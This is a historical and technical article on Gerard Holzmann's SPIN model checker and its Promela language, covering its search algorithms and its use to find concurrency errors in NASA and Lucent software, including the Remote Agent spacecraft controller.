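# Gerard Holzmann's SPIN model checker and its use at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory

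## Protocol checking at Bell Labs and the Promela language, 1980 to 1991

SPIN is a program that looks for design errors in concurrent software, in which several sequences of steps run at the same time and affect one another. A user writes a model, a simplified description of the software, and states the requirements it must meet. SPIN then searches through every order in which the steps could happen and prints any that breaks a requirement. Gerard Holzmann wrote SPIN in 1989 at Bell Labs, the research laboratories of the telephone company AT&T, after nine years of work on similar tools. In 2003 he moved to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds and operates robotic spacecraft, and brought SPIN with him.

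Ordinary testing works tolerably well when a program has one sequence of steps, because the same input gives the same result and a failure can be reproduced. Concurrent software runs several sequences at once, and the result also depends on their relative speeds, which the tester does not control, so a program can pass the same test ten thousand times and fail the next. In *Protocol Structure*, a chapter of his 1991 textbook *Design and Validation of Computer Protocols*, Holzmann pointed out that the behaviour of communication protocols is not always reproducible and that the possible orders of events are too many to check by hand.

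### Two processes and a counter

Take a counter that stands at 0 and two processes, A and B. (A process is one of the sequences of steps that run side by side; programmers also say task or thread.) Each process reads the counter, adds one to the value it read, and writes the sum back. The counter ought to end at 2. Each process reads before it writes, but nothing fixes how A's steps fall relative to B's, which leaves six possible orders, or interleavings:

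| Order of steps | Final value |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 2 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 2 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |

Only two of the six orders give the right total. In the other four, both processes read 0 and both write 1, so one addition is lost. A fault that appears only when processes run in certain orders is called a race condition. In use, the program may fail far less often than four times in six, because the read and the write may be only nanoseconds apart on a real machine, and a tester could see the right total for months. The number of possible orders, or interleavings, also grows fast, from six for two such processes to 90 for three and 113,400 for five.

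The four reads and writes are already a model, since they leave out everything else about the program and the machine. In *Correctness Requirements*, another chapter of the book, Holzmann defines a state of a model as the values of all its variables, the point each process has reached, and the contents of any message channels. The state space is all the states the model can reach and the steps between them. The counter's state space has 13 states. All four faulty interleavings pass through the state in which both processes have read 0 and neither has written. A program that searches states examines that state once, while a list of orderings would repeat it four times.

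A programmer might try to prevent the race with flags. Each process raises its flag, waits until the other process's flag is down, and then accesses the counter. If both processes raise their flags before either checks the other's, both wait forever, which is called a deadlock.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Examples are the absence of deadlock and "the counter never ends at anything but 2". A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "each process eventually finishes" or, in the textbook chapter *An introduction to model checking*, a lift eventually serving every request. No finite wait proves that the lift will never come. But a model with finitely many states can run forever only by returning to an earlier state, so a loop in which the lift never comes shows that a request can go unserved forever. A program can therefore check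 safety by searching for reachable bad states, but to check liveness it must also search for bad cycles, as Godefroid and Holzmann (1993) describe in *On the Verification of Temporal Properties*.

### From Approver to SPIN

Other researchers had used programs to search state spaces before Holzmann did. Between 1976 and 1978 Jan Hajek, at the Technical University in Eindhoven in the Netherlands, used a program named Approver to find errors in a series of published communication protocols. Hajek never disclosed how it worked. At about the same time Colin West, at IBM's research laboratory in Rüschlikon, Switzerland, was building a checker based on a theory by Pitro Zafiropulo. In the historical notes to *Protocol Validation*, the chapter on search methods in his book, Holzmann credits West and Zafiropulo with the first demonstration of what such tools could do. Their checker found flaws in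 X.21 within a few seconds of computer time, although an international standards organisation had scrutinised the protocol for years.

Holzmann's first checker, Pan, found its first error on 21 November 1980, in the control protocol of a Bell Labs data switch. Pan checked only safety properties. Pandora followed in 1982 and Trace in 1983. Supertrace, in 1987, saved memory by recording each visited state as a few bits. SdlValid, for the telephone industry's specification language SDL, came in 1988, and SPIN in 1989. SPIN could also check liveness and other requirements about the order of events, including all those expressible in linear temporal logic. In January 1991 Holzmann released SPIN through netlib, an online software library.

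From Pan onward, these tools searched on the fly, looking for errors while they were still building the state space. *Protocol Validation* sets out the procedure in a few lines of pseudocode. The program tests the initial state, takes one step to a state it has not visited, tests that, and continues until every available step leads to a state it has already recorded. Then it backs up to the last state with an untried step. The states from the start to the current position form a path, and when a test fails, the program can immediately print that path as a counterexample, a step-by-step execution that breaks the requirement. If the program always tries A's step first on the counter model, it finds the wrong total at the eighth of the 13 states.

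This is a depth-first search. A breadth-first search, which tries all paths of one step, then all paths of two, finds the shortest counterexample first, but it has to keep in memory far more states that it hasn't finished exploring. If every state has two successors, then at a depth of n steps the depth-first search holds about n such states and the breadth-first search about 2ⁿ.

Around 1981, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis at Grenoble in France, began a different line of work, developing what became known as logic model checkers. These decide whether a formula in a temporal logic is true of a model. The early ones first built the complete graph of states, then worked out which states satisfied each part of the formula. Unlike Pan, they could therefore handle liveness from the start, but they had to build the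 complete graph even when the error lay a few steps from the beginning. An on-the-fly search generally finds an error sooner and can often handle larger models in the same memory. This advantage shrinks when the design is correct, because a basic on-the-fly search must then visit every reachable state too.

Memory limited the size of a full search. Holzmann estimated in *Protocol Validation* that a machine of the time had one to ten million bytes available and that each state took up to 100 bytes, so a full search broke down at around 100,000 states.

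### Promela

A user describes a model to SPIN in Promela, short for Protocol Meta Language. Holzmann presents the language in *Validation Models*, the fifth chapter of the book. It grew out of Argos, a smaller language of 1983. Much of its notation comes from the programming language C, and its way of writing choices owes a good deal to Edsger Dijkstra and Tony Hoare. The counter looks like this:

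```
byte counter = 0;
byte done = 0;

proctype adder()
{   byte copy;

    copy = counter;
    counter = copy + 1;
    done = done + 1
}

init
{   atomic { run adder(); run adder() };
    (done == 2);
    assert(counter == 2)
}
```

A `byte` holds a whole number from 0 to 255. All processes share the variables declared at the top, while `copy` is private to the process that declares it. The word `proctype` defines a type of process without starting one. Execution begins with the process `init`, which here starts two adders with `run`.

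In Promela, every statement is at each moment either executable or blocked. A condition such as `(done == 2)` is a statement too, and it is executable only when it is true. `init` therefore waits at that line until both adders have finished, and the user doesn't have to write a loop. Most programming languages have no counterpart to this. The last line is an assertion, a condition that must be true whenever a process reaches it. SPIN searches for an execution in which the assertion is false. It finds one here in which both adders copy 0 and then both write 1, so the counter is 1 when `init` reaches the assertion.

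The model puts the read and the write on separate lines because each single statement executes indivisibly, a rule Holzmann states in *Using SPIN*, a later manual. If the model had used `counter = counter + 1`, it would have hidden a race that exists in the software. The variable `done` deliberately relies on the same rule. The 1991 chapter is less precise on this point. In its example, one process adds 1 to a shared variable and another subtracts 1, each after checking that the variable equals 1. Holzmann gives the possible results as 0, 1 or 2 if both processes pass the check, but with indivisible statements the two changes cancel and the result is always 1. Deciding what counts as one step is part of the modelling, and a wrong choice can lead SPIN to report no errors in a faulty design.

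The keyword `atomic` makes a group of statements indivisible. Writing `atomic { copy = counter; counter = copy + 1 }` leaves only the two good orders from the table, so the assertion holds. Using `atomic` also shrinks the state space, and Holzmann recommends it for steps that touch only a process's own variables, where interleaving could make no difference. In 1991 it was an error if any statement after the first in the group blocked. Under the rule in the later manual, another process may take over when a statement blocks, and the group resumes when it can.

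Processes can also communicate by messages. In the next version the counter belongs to one process, and the adders send requests to it:

```
mtype = { add };
chan request = [0] of { byte };

proctype adder() { request!add }

proctype owner()
{   byte counter;

    do
    :: request?add -> counter = counter + 1
    :: (counter == 2) -> break
    od
}

init { atomic { run owner(); run adder(); run adder() } }
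```

An exclamation mark sends a message and a question mark receives one. The number in square brackets is the channel's capacity. With a capacity of 2, both adders could leave their messages in the channel and finish before the owner had started. A channel with a capacity of 0 is a rendezvous channel, which stores nothing, so the sender and receiver must take the step together. A process also blocks when it tries to send to a full channel or receive from an empty one. Races are still possible if two processes read from the same channel, because one can see a message waiting and the other can take it before the first one acts.

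Each double colon between `do` and `od` opens an option, and the first statement of an option is its guard. The process may take any option whose guard is executable. It chooses arbitrarily if there are several and waits if there are none. The loop repeats until a `break`. A group between `if` and `fi` works the same way but runs once. A simulation picks one of the executable options, while an exhaustive search tries them all. To model an unreliable telephone line, a user writes an `if` with one option that passes the message on and another that drops it, and SPIN examines every pattern of losses.

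Without the `break` option, the owner would wait for a third message that never comes. SPIN reports such a halt as a possible deadlock, with no assertion needed, because by default every process must reach the end of its code. Some processes are meant to wait for work indefinitely, and the user marks their waiting points with a label that begins with `end`. A `progress` label marks a step that must keep recurring, and SPIN can look for endless loops that do not include it.

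Promela limits the range of each variable, the number of slots in each channel, and the number of processes. If a process keeps starting copies of itself, `run` eventually becomes unexecutable and the process blocks. Every model therefore has a finite state space, so a search must end given enough memory and time. If it ends without finding a counterexample, the model satisfies the requirements that were checked. There is no such guarantee without bounds, because no algorithm can decide in general whether communicating processes will deadlock when their channels can grow without limit.

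A finite model can still have a very large number of states. In *Protocol Validation*, Holzmann considers two processes, each with 100 states, five local variables of ten values apiece and a five-slot queue for ten kinds of message. Together they have about 10²⁴ conceivable configurations. Most are unreachable, because a protocol is meant to restrict what can happen, but he still expected fairly small protocols to have between 10⁵ and 10⁹ reachable states. The bounds also limit the result, since searching a model with five-slot queues does not by itself show how the protocol behaves with six-slot queues.

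### The 1991 book

*Design and Validation of Computer Protocols* is a textbook more about design than about SPIN. In the preface, Holzmann complains that books on networks describe standard solutions that large organisations have accepted as correct, but don't explain why these solutions work or what pitfalls they avoid.

Holzmann opens the first chapter, *Introduction*, with failures that predate computers. Signalmen at the two ends of the Clayton railway tunnel in England could send each other three telegraph messages: "train in tunnel", "tunnel is free", and "has the train left the tunnel?" In August 1861, a signal failed to turn red behind a train, and a second train followed it in. The signalman at the entrance sent "train in tunnel" again, though the rules gave no meaning to two such messages in a row, and then asked whether the train had left. His colleague had seen one train come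 out and answered that the tunnel was clear. The second train's driver, who had glimpsed a red flag on the way in, had stopped and was backing out when a third train entered. The collision killed 21 people and injured 176. Both signalmen had roughly followed their instructions, which did not cover this situation.

Holzmann's remedy begins with a complete definition of the protocol. *Protocol Structure* lists five things the definition must contain: the service the protocol provides, its assumptions about its environment, the vocabulary of messages, the format of each message, and the procedure rules that govern the exchange. He considers the procedure rules the hardest to design and verify. Promela is a notation for these rules, and it leaves out message formats so that the rules can be studied alone.

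His main example, which W.C. Lynch had criticised in 1968, is a scheme from a computer manufacturer's manual. Two machines send each other characters over a line that sometimes garbles them. Each message also indicates whether the last one arrived intact. A machine that receives a garbled message, or a report of one, sends its previous character again. The scheme doesn't specify when a receiver should store a character, and the obvious fix, storing every character that arrives intact, can store duplicates. If B sends "z", A stores it, and noise garbles A's reply, then B sends "z" again and A stores it a second time.

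In the book, Holzmann demonstrated the failure with a longer sequence and wrote that it took two transmission errors in a row. The *Errata for 'Design and Validation of Computer Protocols'* give the shorter sequence above, in which a single error is enough. The mistake arguably helps his case, because an expert studying a protocol of two rules by hand had missed its simplest failure.

From this he derives ten rules of design. The seventh is to build a high-level model and verify it before implementing anything. Waiting for errors to show up in service is a poor alternative when, in Lynch's words, a bad scheme "will work 'almost' all of the time". The other alternative is proof by hand, and Holzmann works through one for a protocol with four kinds of step. He expects the method to work for ten or twenty kinds, but thinks the credibility of such proofs is at best inversely proportional to their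 length. The ninth rule is to check that the finished implementation is equivalent to the verified design, which a search of the model cannot establish. The tenth is not to skip the first seven, and he says designers break it most often.

The book also served as SPIN's first manual. Two chapters teach Promela, later ones explain the search and the program that performs it, and the appendices contain SPIN's source code and a Promela reference. The *Update History of the SPIN Version 1.0 sources* counts the code in the first printing as version 1.0.

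In *Using the Validator*, Holzmann fixes the deadlock between the flags described above by adding a third variable that records whose turn it is to give way. He credits this scheme to the Dutch mathematician T. Dekker, though his later manual calls the same construction Peterson's algorithm. He first simulates it a few times, remarking that this builds confidence but does not prove the scheme correct. He then runs `spin -a dekker`, which writes a C program specific to that model, and compiles it with `cc -o pan pan.c`. The resulting program, `pan`, which keeps the 1980 tool's name, runs the exhaustive search. In an exercise, he invites readers to use the same method to show that a solution to the mutual exclusion problem published in the *Communications of the ACM* in 1966 is wrong.

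## How SPIN searches a model, and the ACM award, 1991 to 2003

An operating system puts a process to sleep when it needs something from another process that isn't ready yet, and wakes it later. The routines that do this are short but hard to get right. In *The Model Checker SPIN* (1997), Holzmann modelled a pair of these routines from L.M. Ruane's 1990 article on the UTS operating system.

In the model, a server keeps supplying a resource and a client keeps using it up. The client first takes a lock. If the resource is available, the client uses it, releases the lock and starts again. If not, the client sets a flag to ask for a wake-up, changes its status to "asleep", releases the lock and waits for the server to change its status back to "running". The server makes the resource available, waits until the lock is free, and checks the flag. If the flag is set, the server clears it, then checks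 the client's status and wakes the client if it is asleep.

The server only waits for the lock to be free and never takes it, so the client can take the lock a moment later. Suppose the client then raises its flag but has not yet changed its status. The server lowers the flag, finds the client still running, and does nothing. The client then sets its status to "asleep". Its flag is down, so the server never checks it again, and the client sleeps forever.

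This race was discovered only after a period of experimentation. The proposed fix added one line that makes the server wait for the lock a second time after lowering the flag. The client holds the lock while it raises the flag and changes its status, so once the lock is free, the server should find the client asleep and wake it. The designer asked whether a program could have found the original race, and whether the new version was free of races.

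### From a requirement to a cycle

SPIN accepts requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about concurrent systems in the late 1970s. An LTL formula combines statements about single states with operators that specify when those statements hold. `[]p` means p is true now and in every later state, and `<>p` means p is true now or in some later state. `p U q` means q eventually becomes true and p stays true until then. If p stands for "the client has just obtained the resource", the requirement here is `[]<>p`, which means that at every point in an execution, the client will obtain the resource at least once more.

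Formulas like this are easy to get wrong, as Holzmann shows in *Software Model Checking*, a set of lecture notes from about 2000. A user who wants every request to get a response might write `request -> <>response`, but this applies only to a request in the first state. `[](request -> <>response)` covers the whole execution. This second formula is also true of a model in which no request ever occurs, so he recommends checking for that case separately.

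The next step is to negate the formula. The negation of `[]<>p` is `<>[]!p`, which means that from some point on the client never obtains the resource again. SPIN converts this into a Büchi automaton, a small state machine that follows an infinite execution step by step. Some of its states are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts an execution if it can follow it while passing through an accepting state infinitely often. (If an execution ends, SPIN treats its last state as repeating forever.)

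The automaton for `<>[]!p` has two states. It can stay in the first whether p is true or false. Whenever p is false, it may move to the second, an accepting state where it can remain only while p stays false. If p becomes true again, the automaton has no move and that run fails. It therefore accepts exactly the executions in which, from some point on, the client never obtains the resource.

Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper showed in 1983 that every LTL formula has such an automaton. Users of the first SPIN had to work it out by hand, which made mistakes likely. According to Holzmann and Peled's *The State of SPIN*, versions from 2.7 onward do the conversion automatically. The automaton can grow exponentially with the number of temporal operators, but useful formulas seldom have more than two or three operators, and their automata typically have two to five states.

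SPIN then runs the model and the automaton in step, so each state in the search pairs a state of the model with a state of the automaton. Since an endless execution of a finite model must loop, a violation is a cycle that can be reached from the start and passes through an accepting state.

SPIN could instead try to prove directly that the requirement allows every execution of the model. Such a proof needs at least as many states as the model and the automaton have in total, and at most the product of their state counts. Searching for a violation has the same maximum but no minimum, because SPIN abandons an execution as soon as the automaton cannot follow it. This does not reduce the search in the sleeping client example, because the automaton can stay in its first state at every step.

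The search does shrink for a protocol that must deliver messages in order. Wolper had shown that it is enough to test such a protocol with one red and one blue message in an endless stream of white ones. If the sender sends red first, the violation is `!red U blue`, meaning that blue arrives before red. The search can drop each execution as soon as red arrives.

### Finding the cycle with two bits

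The classical way to find cycles is Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm, which sorts states into groups whose members can all reach one another. It attaches two numbers to each state, and in a large search each number takes 32 bits. SPIN uses a nested depth-first search instead. The outer search explores the combined states. After it has explored everything beyond an accepting state, and before it backs out of that state, an inner search starts there and looks for a path back to it. If the inner search finds one, SPIN prints the route from the start to the accepting state, followed by the cycle.

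All the inner searches share one record of visited states, so a full search visits each state at most twice. Sharing the record works only because the inner search waits until the outer one has finished exploring beyond the accepting state. If it started earlier, it could mark as visited some states that a later inner search would need to complete a cycle.

SPIN stores each state once and adds two bits, one for each search. For ten million states, these bits take up 2.5 megabytes, compared with 80 megabytes for the numbers Tarjan's algorithm stores. The nested search may miss some cycles, but it always finds at least one if any exist, and one is enough to refute a requirement. Unlike Tarjan's algorithm, it also works with bit-state hashing.

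### The fix that failed

Holzmann put a `progress` label at the point in the client and server model where the client obtains the resource, which has the same effect as the formula `[]<>p`. He also set SPIN to assume weak fairness, which means that a process that remains able to take a step eventually takes one. Without this assumption, SPIN could report an execution in which the server never runs.

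SPIN found the original race within seconds, and it found that the client could still sleep forever with the proposed fix in place. The client holds the lock when it first checks for the resource, but not when it checks again after waking. The following sequence is possible:

1. The server supplies the resource and sees that the lock is free. The client uses the resource, comes back for more, finds none, and goes to sleep.
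2. The server, still in the same round, sees the flag and wakes the client. The client checks again, this time without the lock, finds nothing, and raises its flag.
3. The server starts a new round and supplies the resource. It lowers the flag and waits for the lock as the fix requires, but the lock is already free. The client's status is still "running", so the server does nothing.
4. The client sets its status to "asleep" and never wakes.

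Holzmann's fix makes the client jump back to the start of the routine when it wakes, so that it takes the lock before checking again. The server's second wait must also stay, because the original race happens even though the client holds the lock.

The model has at most 300 reachable states, and no run took more than 0.1 seconds of processor time. Holzmann thought the problem was subtle enough to stump experienced designers for weeks, but building and checking the model took under an hour. The designer had reasoned correctly about the fix for a client that holds the lock, but overlooked one path through the code on which the client does not hold it.

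### Searching fewer states

Few models are this small, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of processes. Message queues increase the number further. In his lecture notes, Holzmann compares two ways for three users to send requests to a server. If each user has a separate queue with five slots, the queues can be in 6³ = 216 configurations. A single shared queue with 15 slots can be in 21,523,360, because it also records the order in which different users' requests arrived. If that order doesn't matter, the modeller can avoid a hundred-thousandfold increase by using separate queues.

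SPIN can make some reductions of this kind by itself, using a technique called partial-order reduction. The notes give an example with two processes and three variables that start at 0. One process executes `x = 1` and then `g = g + 2`, while the other executes `y = 1` and then `g = g * 2`. The four statements can be interleaved in six ways, but g always ends at 4 if the addition comes first and at 2 if the multiplication does. Swapping `x = 1` with `y = 1`, or either of them with the other process's change to g, makes no difference. A search can therefore cover all six interleavings by trying two.

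Whether two steps can safely change places also depends on the requirement. If x must never be less than y, the order of `x = 1` and `y = 1` matters, and a search that tried only one order could miss the violation, so SPIN has to take the variables in the requirement into account. Most of this analysis happens before the search begins, so the reduction adds little overhead even when it doesn't help. Ching-Tsun Chou and Doron Peled checked the algorithm's correctness with HOL, a program for constructing formal proofs.

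The best case in the 1997 paper is an algorithm in which processes connected in a ring elect a leader from among themselves. The reduction made the number of states grow linearly with the number of processes instead of exponentially. For five processes, SPIN needed at most 108 states to show that there is never more than one leader, and 202 to show that the ring eventually elects one. On more typical models, the reduction saved between 10 and 90 percent of memory and time.

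State compression stores each state in less space without reducing the number of states. A model may have millions of overall states even though each process and channel has only a few hundred local states. SPIN stores each local state once, in a table, and records an overall state as a list of positions in the tables. If a process has at most 256 local states, its entry in the list takes one byte, however large the local state is.

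Holzmann tested the compression on a sliding-window protocol, in which a sender can send several messages before the receiver confirms the first. Without compression, the search stored over two million states in 156 megabytes. Compression cut the memory by 62 percent and increased the running time by about 15 percent.

In another test on the same protocol, he combined compression with partial-order reduction and marked some groups of steps as indivisible. Memory use fell by a factor of 10 and time by a factor of 20. He still expected that SPIN could prove the protocol correct only if sequence numbers had at most five to seven possible values, depending on the machine.

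### Bit-state hashing

Suppose a machine has M bytes of memory and a model has R reachable states of S bytes each. A conventional search runs out of memory after M/S states, so it covers at most M/(R×S) of the reachable states. In Holzmann's example, M is 10⁸, S is 10³ and R is 10⁶, so the search stops after 100,000 of the million states, a coverage of 10 percent. Moving the states to disk did little to help in the 1990s, because at about a hundredth of a second per lookup, ten million states would take more than a day.

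Bit-state hashing records visited states in one long row of bits, all initially 0, instead of storing the states themselves. Two hash functions each turn a state's contents into a number that picks out one position in the row. If either bit is 0, the state is new, so SPIN sets both bits to 1 and explores it. If both are already 1, SPIN assumes it has visited the state and backtracks.

The same 10⁸ bytes contain 800 million bits, and a million states can set at most two million of them. By the formula in Holzmann's *An analysis of bitstate hashing* (1996), about two of the million states would collide with earlier ones. Robert Morris, a colleague at Bell Labs, had described the underlying idea in 1968 and doubted that anyone had tried it.

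Holzmann measured the loss on a data-transfer protocol with 427,567 reachable states of 1,376 bits each, which a full search could cover in 71.83 megabytes. The last column below shows the coverage that the formula gives for a conventional search with the same amount of memory.

| Memory (megabytes) | States reached by bit-state hashing | Coverage | Conventional coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 | 427,459 | 99.9% | 5.8% |
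| 2.09 | 427,097 | 99.9% | 2.9% |
| 1.05 | 425,576 | 99.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.524 | 420,961 | 98.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.262 | 366,438 | 85.7% | 0.4% |

Bit-state hashing reached 98.5 percent of the states with less than 1 percent of the memory needed for a full search. It missed the other 6,606 states, any of which could contain an error. When two states collide, SPIN does not explore from the second, so it can also miss states that are reachable only through that one. Every counterexample is a real execution of the model, so the method never reports a false error, but a run that finds no error doesn't prove that the model has none.

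The user usually cannot calculate what share of the states a run covered, because the total number of states is unknown. SPIN gives an indirect indication of coverage, which is the ratio of bits available to states reached. Holzmann advised trusting a run only if this ratio was above 100. In his test, a ratio of 128 corresponded to 99.9 percent coverage, and a ratio of about 4 corresponded to 93 percent.

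A user with time to spare can repeat the search with different hash functions, since two states that collide under one pair will probably not collide under another. If each run independently misses a fraction p of the states, t runs together miss pᵗ. With p at one tenth, six runs should miss, on average, fewer than one of the 427,567 states. The runs are not fully independent, though. If only a single long path leads to a state, a collision anywhere along that path hides the state, and this risk recurs in every run. The method works better when many paths lead to each state, which Holzmann considered a reasonable assumption for concurrent systems. He still saw little use in more than a modest number of runs.

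Wolper and Denis Leroy proposed two alternatives in 1993. One used 20 hash functions instead of two, which gives better coverage when memory is fairly plentiful but can take ten times as long. The other, hash-compact, stored a 64-bit number for each state. On Holzmann's protocol, hash-compact reached every state with 4.19 megabytes of memory, slightly better than bit-state hashing, but only 15.3 percent of states with 0.524 megabytes. Dillinger and Manolios later compared the methods and concluded that each suits some situations, and that Holzmann's two hash functions are the best choice when the number of states is completely unknown.

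### From seven days to seven seconds

In 1980 Holzmann used Pan, his first checker, on a model of an experimental Bell Labs telephone switch called Tpc, short for "The phone company". Pan uncovered several design problems, but a full search was far beyond the best machines of the time. In his lecture notes, Holzmann gives the running time of a full search as 7 days in 1980 and 7 seconds some twenty years later.

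That is a speed-up of 86,400 times, and most of it came from hardware. Holzmann assumes that the speed and memory of the best available machine doubled every 18 months, which gives a factor of about 10,000 over 20 years and leaves a factor of about 8 for better algorithms. If machines had doubled in speed only every two years, they would account for a factor of about 1,000 and the algorithms for 84. These factors cover only time. Bit-state hashing and partial-order reduction also greatly reduced the memory that Tpc required, and no machine in 1980 had enough.

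### The award and the 2003 book

By Holzmann and Peled's count, SPIN had well over two thousand installations by 1996, split about evenly between universities and industry. Its users began holding annual workshops in 1995. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, gave Holzmann its Software System Award for 2001. He received it in April 2002, so some sources call it the 2002 award.

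IBM funded the $10,000 prize. According to ACM's *Software System Award* page (2005), the award goes to software with "a lasting influence, reflected in contributions to concepts, in commercial acceptance, or both". Earlier winners include Unix, the typesetting program TeX, the internet protocols TCP/IP and the World Wide Web, most of which had far more users than SPIN.

Holzmann's *The SPIN Model Checker* (2003) replaced the 1991 book as the manual. The 1991 book predated SPIN's partial-order reduction and its conversion of LTL formulas, so for years users had to look these up in research papers. The new book is mainly about the tool. InformIT's page for it (2004) lists 19 chapters, five of which cover the theory, including Büchi automata, the search algorithms and the ways of saving memory. Holzmann told the University of Twente that SPIN's great strength was that "programmers do not need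 to know all the theory it incorporates".

Other chapters explain how to choose what to leave out of a model, how to draw a requirement as a timeline of events instead of writing a formula, how to generate models from C programs automatically, and how to embed C code in a Promela model. An appendix called "The Great Debates" covers disputes in the field, including depth-first versus breadth-first search and Tarjan's algorithm versus the nested search.

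## From models to real code: a telephone switch, Cassini and Deep Space 1, 1997 to 2002

Holzmann took under an hour to model and check the sleeping client, but that program was a pair of short routines. Modeling a larger program accurately could take even a skilled user days or weeks. Glück and Holzmann (2002) write in *Using SPIN Model Checking for Flight Software Verification* that programmers tended to keep changing the program in the meantime, so the model was probably never quite up to date. If SPIN reported an error, the programmers could easily dismiss it, because they knew the real program had changed. If SPIN reported none, the mismatch was even harder to deal with.

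### Models written by hand

NASA launched the Cassini spacecraft towards Saturn in 1997 with two control processors. According to *Inspiring Applications of Spin*, a page from the SPIN project, the check on Cassini covered how one processor hands control to the other. Francis Schneider of JPL carried it out with Holzmann and two researchers from West Virginia University. In *Validating Requirements for Fault Tolerant Systems Using Model Checking* (1997), Schneider, Easterbrook and colleagues report that they left out detail unrelated to the problem until SPIN could search the whole state space. They found one error in the detailed requirements and two places where requirements were missing or ambiguous. The search was exhaustive only for the model, which covered part of the specification.

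For another NASA centre, Langley, Dimitri Naydich and John Nowakowski tried to check the mode logic of an aircraft's flight guidance system. The modes determine how the system generates the pitch and roll commands that steer the aircraft. Rockwell, the manufacturer, had specified the logic in tables with about 30 input variables, some with thousands of possible values, and about 60 internal variables. *Flight Guidance System Validation using SPIN* (Naydich and Nowakowski, 1998) translated the tables into a single Promela process. Partial-order reduction could not help, because a single process has no interleavings to skip.

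They reduced the inputs instead. Airspeed ranged from 0 to 512, but the mode logic depended only on whether it was above a fixed limit and, if so, whether by more than 10. Three values were therefore enough. They removed the aircraft's heading because it had no effect on the modes. An exhaustive search was still impossible, so they used bit-state hashing with 32 hash functions.

The developers had already inspected the specification by hand several times, but SPIN found two violations of its requirements. One occurs when an aircraft on approach is following a localizer, a radio beam aligned with the runway, and the signal changes to that of a VOR, a beacon for general navigation. The system should then leave its approach mode. It stays in that mode because the tables cover changes of source or frequency but not changes of signal type.

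The other violation occurs only when the pilot presses the altitude switch just as the system starts to capture an altitude selected earlier. The system can then have "altitude select" as its active vertical mode while another variable lists the same function as only armed. Naydich and Nowakowski saw no obvious correction and left the problem to the designers.

SPIN also listed a mode change that its search had never reached. The search was partial and could have missed it, but the two men worked out from the tables that the two events the change requires can never coincide. They could not rule out further errors in the rest of the specification.

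### The Remote Agent in 1997

The Remote Agent was an AI-based controller that NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL developed to run a spacecraft with little help from the ground. Its planner worked out the activities needed to reach a goal, its Executive carried them out, and a third component diagnosed failures and suggested remedies. NASA planned to test it on Deep Space 1, a technology-testing spacecraft launched in October 1998.

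In April and May 1997, while the Remote Agent was still in development, researchers at Ames used SPIN to check part of the Executive. Holzmann was not among them. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes this work and what happened in space two years later.

The Executive runs many tasks at once, and they can conflict. One may turn a camera on while another turns it off, so a task must lock a condition such as "the camera is on" in a shared table before bringing it about. A locked condition can still fail unexpectedly, so a background process called the daemon compares the lock table with a database of what is currently true on board. The daemon sleeps until the table or the database changes. If a locked condition no longer holds, the daemon must interrupt the tasks that depend on it.

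This part of the Executive consisted of about 3,000 lines of LISP, a language long popular in AI research. The Ames team kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details, and allowed only a few tasks and conditions. The resulting model had 500 lines of Promela. Writing it took about 12 person-weeks, partly because LISP can express much that Promela cannot. Checking it took about one more week. The searches were small, typically covering 3,000 to 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds.

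The team checked two requirements:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends. The team wrote this as an assertion at the end of each task.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it ends, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it. In LTL this has the form `[](broken -> <>informed)`.

They found five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The first requirement was violated when the daemon interrupted a task that was about to release a lock, and the task ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the surrounding code against such an interruption, but not the release itself.

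One of the other errors was in the daemon. In simplified form, its loop looks like this:

```
do
:: check_locks;
   if
   :: (events == seen) -> wait_for_event
   :: else -> seen = events
   fi
od
```

Here `events` counts the changes to the lock table and the database, and `seen` is the count that the daemon last noted. The comparison is there to catch changes that happen while the daemon is busy checking. SPIN produced this counterexample:

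1. The daemon checks the locks and finds nothing wrong.
2. It compares the two counts. They are equal, so it takes the first option.
3. Before it reaches `wait_for_event`, a locked condition fails. The count goes up and a signal goes out to wake the daemon, which is not yet asleep.
4. The daemon executes `wait_for_event` and goes to sleep. It has missed the signal, so it does not interrupt the tasks that rely on the failed condition.

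The sleeping client had a similar flaw, since another process could act between a test and the sleep that followed it. The Ames team proposed putting the test and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code in which the scheduler cannot switch to another task.

The Remote Agent's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise. All five were in the LISP code as well as in the model. But the team had not proved that its simplifications preserved errors, so the program may have contained others that the model left out.

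### Producing models by machine

Modelling the Executive had taken about twelve times as much work as checking it. At Bell Labs, by then part of Lucent Technologies, Holzmann was already working on model extraction, a way to produce models directly from source code. Holzmann, Lane Thompson and Winterbottom filed for a patent on the technique in December 1998, under the title *Method and apparatus for testing event driven software*. Holzmann and his colleague Margaret Smith presented it in *A Practical Method for Verifying Event-Driven Software* (1999).

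They applied it to PathStar, a Lucent switch for telephone calls and data, whose call-processing software was written in C. A model extractor first parses the program, as a compiler does, and works out which statements can follow which. It writes this control structure in Promela but leaves the statements in C. During a search, SPIN chooses which process moves next and executes that process's C statement as one step. As in hand-written Promela, this can hide a race inside a single statement such as `shared++`. Extraction is almost instantaneous, so users can repeat it whenever the program changes.

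A person still has to write a test harness, a short file that specifies which parts of the program the extractor should include and which it should replace with simple stand-ins. The harness must also represent the outside world, which for a telephone switch means subscribers who lift the receiver, hang up, briefly press the hook or dial digits. An extra process can produce these events in any order, including impossible orders such as lifting the receiver twice without hanging up. If the software handles all such sequences correctly, it also handles everything real subscribers can do. When it fails on a sequence, someone has to check whether that sequence could really occur. After several days of changes to the program, updating the harness typically took minutes.

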